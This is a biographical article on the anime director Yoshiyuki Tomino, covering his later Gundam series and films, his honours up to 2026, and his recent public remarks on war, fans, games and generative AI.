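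Late in 1985, Sunrise decided to continue Gundam for another year. Tomino said the studio felt like runners who had finished a ten-kilometre race and been told to run another ten. He said he had made *Zeta* as he pleased and now wanted to react against it. In interviews collected in Gundam Unofficial's *Gundam ZZ in Newtype*, he promised "a light Gundam" with a simpler story. *Mobile Suit Gundam ZZ* (1 March 1986 to 31 January 1987, 47 episodes) begins with Judau Ashta and his friends, cheerful young scavengers who try to steal the Zeta Gundam. Tomino himself proposed that the new robot combine from separate parts, as the super robots had, and he defended the idea to fans who objected.

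By the summer, viewers were writing to Tomino that they preferred something dark and difficult. The series became more serious from August. Tomino said that "various factors" would otherwise have forced it off the air, and he thanked the staff members who had argued for the change. Staff also persuaded him to spare Judau's younger sister, Leina, who died in his outline. After Endo timidly objected, Tomino revised it and wrote in large letters that Leina came back to life thanks to the staff.

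On 2 September 1986, Tomino asked the magazine *Newtype* to record that he was already planning another television sequel. He didn't want people to say he was merely following the business if Sunrise ordered one later. He also said he might be a planner rather than a creator. He said a film needed someone like James Cameron, whose *Aliens* had discarded the atmosphere of the film before it. He thought a week of Cameron's advice would cost 20 million yen at most, but nobody would pay for it.

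### Char's Counterattack and F91

The sequel became a film, *Char's Counterattack* (March 1988). Char tries to drop an asteroid on the Earth to force humanity into space, and he and Amuro disappear as Amuro stops it. Tomino told Anno that he had intended to settle the two men's rivalry ever since he planned *Zeta*, and had reduced Char's role in that series to save him for later.

His three *Hathaway's Flash* novels (1989–90) follow Hathaway Noa, a young man from the film who becomes a terrorist fighting the Federation. Shukou Murase has directed film versions, the first released in 2021 and the second in 2026.

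Murase had been an animation director on Tomino's next film, *Mobile Suit Gundam F91* (March 1991). It is set thirty years after *Char's Counterattack* and has an entirely new cast. Yasuhiko, who designed the characters, remembered Tomino announcing, "It's family from now on!" The heroine, Cecily, learns that her relatives are aristocrats who have invaded her home colony. In Ultimate Mark's *Gundam F91 4K Remaster Box*, Murase said that Tomino asked the animators for "movie cuts, not anime cuts", and wanted them to think about why each shot began and ended where it did. But Sunrise planned the work on the scale of an extended television series, and those ambitions had faded by the halfway point.

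The film went into cinemas without some scenes that the studio hadn't finished. Tomino had meant it to open a television series, but no series followed. In 2002 he said he had felt more strongly that *Gundam* was over at that point than at the end of the original.

### Victory Gundam and the DVD he told people not to buy

Sunrise still came back to Tomino for *Mobile Suit Victory Gundam*, which ran for 51 episodes from 2 April 1993 to 25 March 1994. Its hero, Üso, is thirteen, the youngest in any of Tomino's *Gundam* series, and fights an empire that worships a queen called Maria and executes people by guillotine. Tomino had been thinking about the wars in Yugoslavia and what happens between small communities when no higher authority can restrain them. He chose the name Maria because he thought it was the most common woman's name in the world. He said the guillotine was the first machine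 made to extend the human hand in killing, and so was just like a mobile suit.

Tomino meant Üso to be his ideal child, sincere and determined to live, in a world that adults had ruined. The story is very hard on him, and Anno said that many children stopped watching when Üso's mother died. Üso's neighbour Katejina joins the enemy, and the last scene suggests that she has gone blind. Anno found this contrived and asked why she hadn't lost an arm or a leg. Tomino replied that the television codes didn't allow it.

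Wave Motion Cannon's *Hideaki Anno VS. Yoshiyuki Tomino* (2016) translates a talk between the two men from the July 1994 issue of *Animage*. Tomino said there that the series "went off in all directions". He had been told to plan it for the evening peak, but it aired at 5 p.m. on Fridays, when mostly small children were watching. The new Gundam didn't appear until the fourth episode, which caused trouble with the sponsors, so the studio showed that episode first and turned the earlier three into flashbacks. Anno still considered it the best television anime of recent years.

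Tomino went much further on 26 November 2003, in an interview for the DVD set's booklet. The headline was "This DVD is unwatchable, so don't buy it!!" He wanted the warning printed on the outside of the box, though he suspected that it would increase sales. The full account, in Gundam Unofficial's *Victory Gundam DVD Memorial Box*, is mostly about the company. While he was making the series, Sunrise's managers were negotiating its sale to the toy maker Bandai. They told him they would be in trouble without him, and he learned of the sale only after the broadcast, when the managers all resigned. On the morning of the interview, he had looked through the staff list and seen no sign of the influence of the managers he had known since the 1970s. He now thought this explained why he had received so little support.

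He also blamed Bandai for the enemy's flying battleships, which look like gigantic motorcycles and run over towns. A powerful executive summoned him to the head office around the start of production and ordered him to include them. Machines with huge tyres then spread through the series.

Some of these complaints are better supported than others. Tomino was guessing when he said that Sunrise had wanted a new *Gundam* only because of the sale. His memory of the battleships is first-hand, and the same booklet reproduces the drawings of them that Bandai submitted, which were reportedly left over from an earlier robot show. He also blamed himself. He said that a better director's proposal would have convinced the executive, and he told apologetic colleagues at the wrap party that the fault lay in the storyboards. But he could not forgive the fact that none of the managers or investors had talked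 to him about it properly in ten years.

After *Victory* he told Sunrise that he couldn't do any more, and younger directors took over. He suggested making the next series, *Mobile Fighter G Gundam* (1994), a fighting show, and he supported it publicly.

### Turn A Gundam

Sunrise's new president, Takayuki Yoshii, asked Tomino in April 1997 for a series to mark *Gundam*'s twentieth anniversary. Before a broadcaster was confirmed, Tomino made *Brain Powerd* (1998), a 26-episode series about living machines, for the satellite channel WOWOW. *Turn A Gundam* followed on Fuji TV, running for 50 episodes from 9 April 1999 to 14 April 2000.

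By then there were several incompatible versions of *Gundam*, because the three series by other directors each had their own calendar and history. Tomino explained in 2002 that he could either disown everything from *F91* onwards or accept all of it. Disowning it would have been easier, but he knew that people liked *G Gundam* and its successor, *Gundam Wing*, and a series that rejected them would have been "all about me". He chose to accept everything, and the title reflects this with the symbol ∀, an upside-down A that means "for all" in logic.

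The story is set in the distant future, when people on Earth have steam engines, early cars and biplanes, and no memory of anything more advanced. Loran Cehack comes from the Moon, where another branch of humanity has kept its technology and is waiting to return. He lands in North America to find out whether the Earth is habitable, and spends two years as a chauffeur for a mine-owning family. When the Moon's army arrives with mobile suits, a statue that the townspeople honour in their coming-of-age ceremony cracks open, revealing the Turn A Gundam. Both sides start digging and find machines in hills all over the Earth, where microscopic robots have preserved them for thousands of years. Some are recognisable from the older programmes.

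Late in the series the characters see records of the Dark History, which contain scenes from earlier *Gundam* series by Tomino and others. All those wars, it seems, belong to one forgotten past, and the Turn A helped to end it by releasing a swarm of tiny machines that reduced civilisation to dust. Viewers who know the old shows can therefore see in the excavation scenes what the militia is about to bring back, while the diggers are simply pleased to have found a weapon.

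It doesn't quite work as a chronology, because each of the separate histories would need its own place in the sequence and perhaps its own collapse, and nobody has explained how they fit together. Tomino seems not to mind, and at an event in August 2015 he said he would like fans to create their own complete history of *Gundam*.

The mood is much lighter than in *Victory*. There are deaths, including that of Loran's employer in the first attack, but there are also festivals, bread-making and laundry. The Moon's queen, Dianna, changes places with a young woman from Loran's household who looks exactly like her, and learns what her subjects' invasion has done. She keeps trying to negotiate, but belligerent people on both sides keep wrecking the talks. Loran looks for ways to use his robot without killing. At the end a cocoon seals up the two most dangerous machines, and he goes to live quietly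 in the country with Dianna. In 2009 Tomino told Simmons that a fantasy like *Gundam* "can show a dark future in a light way", which describes this series better than any of his earlier ones.

The American designer Syd Mead, known for *Blade Runner*, drew the robot. Its large moustache-like crest divided fans before the series started. Tomino had rejected Mead's first design as too unlike a Gundam and used it for an enemy machine. SoraNews24's *Gundam creator expresses disappointment over current state of anime voice acting* (2014) reports that Tomino still had some regrets about the collaboration. He edited the series into two films, which opened on consecutive days in February 2002.

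Tomino made *Overman King Gainer* (2002–03), an upbeat adventure about people leaving their domed cities, and in 2003 he recommended it to anyone thinking of buying *Victory*. He then remade *Zeta* as three films, *A New Translation* (2005–06), in which Kamille keeps his sanity. Endo wondered who had come up with the second film's subtitle, *Lovers*, which seemed so unlike Tomino, but later found it in a proposal he had written himself in 1998.

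### Reconguista in G

*Gundam Reconguista in G* was Tomino's first *Gundam* television series in fifteen years. He wrote all the scripts himself, and it ran for 26 episodes from October 2014 to March 2015. It is set in another age after the Universal Century, when a religion forbids technical progress beyond a certain point and treats a space elevator, the Capital Tower, as sacred. The Earth's energy comes down the tower in "photon batteries" made in colonies near Venus, so the country that controls the tower controls everyone's power supply.

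The system is breaking down when the story begins. Somebody has been passing old blueprints to the nations of Earth, which are building mobile suits again. Bellri Zenam, a cadet who guards the tower, captures one from pirates and finds that he can pilot it. He traces the batteries to their source, by way of the Moon, and learns that the man behind the blueprints wanted war because he thought it would make humanity stronger.

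Before the broadcast, Tomino said existing fans wouldn't understand the series and should show it to their children and grandchildren. "We can't expect anything from people in their 20s, 30s, or 40s," he told the magazine *Spa!*, SoraNews24 reported. The nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011 had convinced him that adults could not clean up their own messes. He hoped that a story about where energy comes from would lead young viewers to act within ten years. But the series aired late at night, when few children were probably watching.

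Many of those who did watch couldn't follow the story. Characters talk past each other about factions that nobody has introduced, and alliances change from one episode to the next. *Anime News Network Editorial by Adam Beach* describes online reviewers with "no functional understanding" of events, and quotes Tomino as saying in 2015, "Frankly, I didn't think it would be this horrible." Tomino also said that if people couldn't follow it because he was bad at his job, he could only apologise. The critic Tsunehiro Uno defended the series and thought the disorientation was partly deliberate. Beach calls the disc sales middling, though a total of 76,419 made the series the 22nd best-selling anime in Japan in 2015.

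Tomino spent much of the seven years after *Gundam Reconguista in G* aired revising it into five films. They came out between 29 November 2019 and 5 August 2022, with a delay during the pandemic. He told Animation Magazine that anyone who finds their own work unfinished naturally wants to fix it. He had long believed that films suited his stories better. In Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Interview with Yoshiyuki Tomino, the Creator of Gundam*, he said that television chops the content into pieces, and that joining several episodes lets viewers see what they were about.

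The films add and revise scenes but keep the plot and most of the incidents. Together they last about eight hours, longer than the three *Gundam* films, which had to cover 43 episodes. They therefore help mainly by making the story continuous, and a viewer still has to keep track of nearly as many factions. Tomino's intended audience also stayed the same. Around the opening of the first film, according to Anime News Network (2019), he called it "a film I want kids to see" and said that their parents would definitely not understand it.

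## What honours and what role does Tomino have today, and what does he say in public?

Tomino was 80 when the last *Reconguista* film opened in August 2022. By then, fans and festivals had been giving him prizes for more than forty years, but most of his Japanese government honours date from 2019 or later.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Work or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Anime Grand Prix | Readers of *Animage* | *Mobile Suit Gundam* |
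| 1980 (second half) | Anime Grand Prix | Readers of *Animage* | *Space Runaway Ideon* |
| 2006 | Best Director | Tokyo International Anime Fair | *Zeta Gundam: Heirs to the Stars* |
| 2009 | Leopard of Honour | Locarno film festival | His robot animation, during a retrospective of anime |
| 2019 | Commissioner's commendation | Agency for Cultural Affairs | Long career as a director, and training younger people |
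| 2021 | Person of Cultural Merit | Japanese government | Contribution to culture |
| 2025 | Membership | Japan Art Academy | Bringing a realistic view of war and history to robot anime |
| 2026 | Order of the Rising Sun, Gold Rays with Neck Ribbon | Japanese government | Services to arts and culture |

*Animage* announced in its January 1980 issue that *Gundam* had won the prize, which was in its first year. The series beat the hit film version of *Galaxy Express 999*. The 2006 prize was for the first of the *Zeta* films. Mays (2006), in *Tokyo Anime Fair*, also lists the film among the winning features, though *Fullmetal Alchemist* took the main award.

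The Italian director Maurizio Nicchetti presented Tomino's award at Locarno, in Switzerland, on the night the festival showed the first *Gundam* film. Isao Takahata received the same award that year. In 1981, he had questioned Tomino about the series' all-Japanese and European cast. The retrospective's curator, Carlo Chatrian, said in Swissinfo's *Locarno underlines the impact of anime* that he wanted to show how work that people in the 1970s had thought primitive and bad for children had become a lasting part of their lives.

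In 2019 the Agency for Cultural Affairs commended 74 people and organisations, including Tomino. It chose him partly for "striving to train the next generations" (Gundam.info, the official franchise site, *"Mobile Suit Gundam" Director Yoshiyuki Tomino Awarded Commendation from the Commissioner for*, 2019). Two years later the government named him and 20 others Persons of Cultural Merit. Hayao Miyazaki had received the same honour in 2012 (Mateo, *Gundam Creator Yoshiyuki Tomino, Manga Creator Yumiko Ōshima Honored as Persons of*, 2021).

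The Japan Art Academy has at most 120 members, who serve for life and vote on new ones. Its announcement of that year's candidates, *令和６年度日本芸術院会員候補者の決定について* (2025), also praises Tomino's books on directing technique and their influence on younger people in the field. The list of awards that he checked for the Academy includes his 2003 Tokyo Anime Award but leaves out the 2006 one and both *Animage* prizes.

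The government announced Tomino's Order of the Rising Sun, Gold Rays with Neck Ribbon, on 29 April 2026. The official list, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *令和８年春の叙勲* (2026), gives his legal name, 富野喜幸, with his professional name in brackets. The award is the third of the order's six classes. Most of the others who received it that spring were former mayors, company presidents, lawyers and officials, but the manga artist Machiko Satonaka also received it. Tomino said he was truly happy and credited his staff, who make the works by hand. "I'm basically taking a background role," he added, in Jiji Press' *Japan Recognizes 3,875 People in 2026 Spring Honors* (2026).

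### Exhibitions in the museums and at home

Six Japanese museums organised a touring exhibition, "The World of Yoshiyuki Tomino", which began in 2019. Tomino had told them it was impossible. A director's work is harder to exhibit than a painter's because it consists largely of decisions about other people's drawings. The seven curators showed how the programmes came about, using more than 3,000 items, including cels, character designs, original poster art and Tomino's handwritten storyboards. Visitors needed to allow more than four hours to see all the film clips, according to the press release for the Kobe run, Hyogo Prefectural Museum of Art's *富野由悠季の世界* (2019). That run lasted from 12 October to 22 December 2019.

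Odawara, where Tomino grew up feeling like an outsider, has also honoured him. The city made him a hometown ambassador in July 2021 and gave him its Citizen's Merit Award in February 2022 (Cayanan, 2026, *Gundam Creator Yoshiyuki Tomino, Manga Creator Machiko Satonaka Inducted Into Order of*). In August 2026, it was preparing a large exhibition about his career (Schmurz, 2026, *Yoshiyuki Tomino célébré dans sa ville natale avec une grande exposition*).

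### Does Tomino work for Sunrise?

Sunrise, which some biographies name as Tomino's employer, ceased to exist as a studio in April 2022, when its owner reorganised it into Bandai Namco Filmworks, according to Gundam Unofficial's *Sunrise World Creator Interviews*. The name survives as a label. It is doubtful that Tomino was an employee even before then, since the old Sunrise hired its directors for one project at a time.

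Neither Tomino nor the company seems to have published the terms on which he works now. The career summary he checked for the Academy names no studio, but it also omits his years on the staff of Mushi Production, so it is weak evidence that he is freelance. Still, the evidence best fits a freelance director whom the company credits as an originator of *Gundam*. New *Gundam* series still carry the "original story" credit he shared with Hajime Yatate in 1979, even when someone else directs them.

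Tomino's formal post is outside the studio, as an adviser to the Anime Tourism Association since 2024. He was the first chairman of the association, which was founded in 2016 to connect fans' visits to the real settings of anime with local businesses. Shoji Kawamori, the co-creator of the rival robot series *Macross*, has since succeeded him as chairman, according to their conversation on shojikawamori.jp, *TOMINO Yoshiyuki × KAWAMORI Shoji* (2024).

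### Gundam without Tomino

Other directors have been making *Gundam* since 1989, and they now make nearly all of it. Kazuya Tsurumaki directed *Mobile Suit Gundam GQuuuuuuX* (2025), a joint production of Sunrise and Hideaki Anno's Studio Khara, and Anno wrote part of it. The series relies heavily on Tomino's characters and fictional history. It starts from the first episode of his series but changes one event, so that Char steals the Gundam and Zeon wins the war. The main story, set five years later, follows a schoolgirl who joins illegal mobile suit duels. Another title, *RG XARX-Zero*, is due in 2027.

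The company credits this variety for *Gundam*'s long life. Makoto Asanuma, chairman of Bandai Namco Filmworks, discussed the franchise's longevity with the president of the internet company Mixi in October 2026. Amber V (2026), in *Gundam's longevity comes from embracing change over "fundamentalism," says Bandai Namco Filmworks*, reports that the franchise's revenue is at a record high as its fiftieth anniversary approaches. Asanuma said that largely the same core team made the first three series, and that *Gundam* would normally have continued that way if different creators hadn't become involved. In his view, insisting that a series must be a certain way gradually exhausts it. He cited the martial arts series *G Gundam* as an example of a change that baffled fans of the original.

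Asanuma has a commercial reason to like this explanation, and record revenue can't show which of the new works deserve the credit. But Tomino isn't a fundamentalist about *Gundam*. He suggested making *G Gundam* a fighting show, and in *Turn A* he found a place for every version of *Gundam*, including those he hadn't made. His objection to the newer works is about how they treat war.

In August 2026 Tomino was also working on a new project, which he said would be a masterpiece if he was allowed to produce it, according to Automaton's *Mobile Suit Gundam creator Yoshiyuki Tomino suggests modern anime and films lack* (2026). His condition suggests that he still needed somebody's approval or money. He has kept the title and story secret, so it isn't clear whether it is a *Gundam* work. According to an earlier Automaton headline, it will have an unexpected twist because "people don't think anymore".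 In 2025 he said he wanted his next work to reflect current wars, such as those involving Ukraine and Israel (Iikura-Gross, 2025, *Gundam's Yoshiyuki Tomino Wants Next Work to Reflect Current Wars Such as*).

### War, politics and the fans

That 2025 remark came from an interview that the broadcaster NHK showed on 17 June, for the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Tomino said that he felt no experience of war in the *Gundam* series his younger colleagues were making. In another comment that year, he called their works "just picture stories" and complained that fans talk about how cool the mobile suit battles are. He blamed himself, saying, "That is my responsibility for not having taught them," although the Agency for Cultural Affairs had commended him six years earlier for teaching younger colleagues. He also blamed the press, telling Kyodo News that it had failed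 to pass on the voices of real soldiers and of the politicians who ordered suicide attacks.

He was harsher in the May 2026 issue of *Animage*. He said that many *Gundam* fans make statements that are far from anti-war and seem stuck in the mindset of "mere military geeks", so perhaps nothing of substance is getting across. Amber V (2026), in *Mobile Suit Gundam creator Yoshiyuki Tomino thinks many of his fans are*, connects this to his disappointment with Japanese politics. In the same issue, Tomino said that dictatorships usually come about through elections and that he thought this was happening in Japan. He also called "the foolish crowd of ignorant people" dreadful.

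The word "usually" is doubtful, since many dictators have taken power in military coups. But Tomino's work has long shown a fear of crowds. In the twelfth episode of the first *Gundam*, Gihren Zabi turns his brother's state funeral into a rally for the war, and the people of Zeon chant in response. His father later compares him to Hitler. The rally is also one of the most exciting scenes in the series, which may help explain why some viewers remember the chant better than the warning about crowds.

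The machines' realistic detail has the same effect, giving military enthusiasts a lot to study. Tomino sketched many of the machines himself, and his shows helped to sell the model kits. People can like the Zaku and still notice that there is a person inside it. Even allowing for the sponsors' demands, it seems unfair to scold them for admiring things that Tomino and his colleagues worked hard to make admirable.

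Tomino's complaint is also hard to reconcile with what he told Osmond in 2015, that he hadn't wanted to steer children towards an ideology. If a story gives both sides' reasons and leaves viewers to judge, some will reach conclusions he dislikes. He didn't say how he knew what fans in general think, and those who post about weapons online are easier to find than those who quietly understood his point.

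His criticism of younger directors is weaker still. Tomino was three when the war ended. He remembers incendiary bombs falling near his home town, but he can't have learned most of what he knows about war that way, and he said in 2003 that later generations might only ever understand it through film. At least one younger director, Fumihiko Takayama, seems to have understood war without living through it. It is hard to think of a clearer reply to the fans Tomino was complaining about than Takayama's six-part video series, *Mobile Suit Gundam 0080: War in the Pocket* (1989). In it, a boy who thinks mobile suits are wonderful befriends a Zeon pilot. The pilot dies fighting a Gundam, and the boy learns too late that his neighbour is flying it.

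### Games, digital film and generative AI

Tomino had been just as blunt in a keynote speech at the 2009 CESA Developers Conference, a Japanese event for video game developers. He said that games brought "no productivity at all" and that consoles were "just consuming electricity". He told the developers to worry less about advanced technology and more about the quality of their games, and he compared their situation with that of animation.

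The advice was reasonable, but the insult applies equally to a television showing *Gundam*. People play games for the same reasons they watch cartoons, and few expect to produce anything by it. Games have also helped his older work, since the *Super Robot Wars* series, which brings together robots from many programmes, has introduced *Zambot 3*, *Daitarn 3* and *Dunbine* to players born long after the broadcasts.

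He made a more careful version of the same argument in 2026, in an interview with Kyodo News about his decoration. He said film students in his youth pursued a "sense of wonder". To produce it, he explained, a director might follow five or six ordinary shots with one that makes viewers follow the characters with their eyes. The next shot shows an enormous background, and viewers become absorbed in the story as they search it for the characters. Computer graphics can now show anything, which leaves less room for surprise, and he thought many films show off their graphics simply because somebody went to the trouble of making them. He also disliked close-ups so sharp that the actors' pores are visible, saying "there are characters whose pores we don't want to see".

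Tomino named no films, so it is difficult to judge how common the fault is. Directors can use the sequence he described with digital tools, and he did call computer graphics convenient. He directed a computer-animated short, *Ring of Gundam*, for the franchise's thirtieth anniversary in 2009. Hand-drawn animation has also been used to show things off. The robot shows of the 1970s repeated their transformation scenes every week because a toy company wanted children to see them, and Tomino directed some of those scenes. His argument is more convincing as advice on staging than as an account of decline.

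When the interviewer asked about generative AI, Tomino gave a very short answer about directing. He said that AI was becoming increasingly convenient but that many people can't judge whether it suits a drama. He then said that directors no longer exercise their eye, and returned to the subject of close-ups. In an interview with the business magazine *Toyo Keizai*, he criticised the films Disney has made since it gave up drawing by hand. GamerBraves reports that he was optimistic in that interview that AI would not replace human animators.
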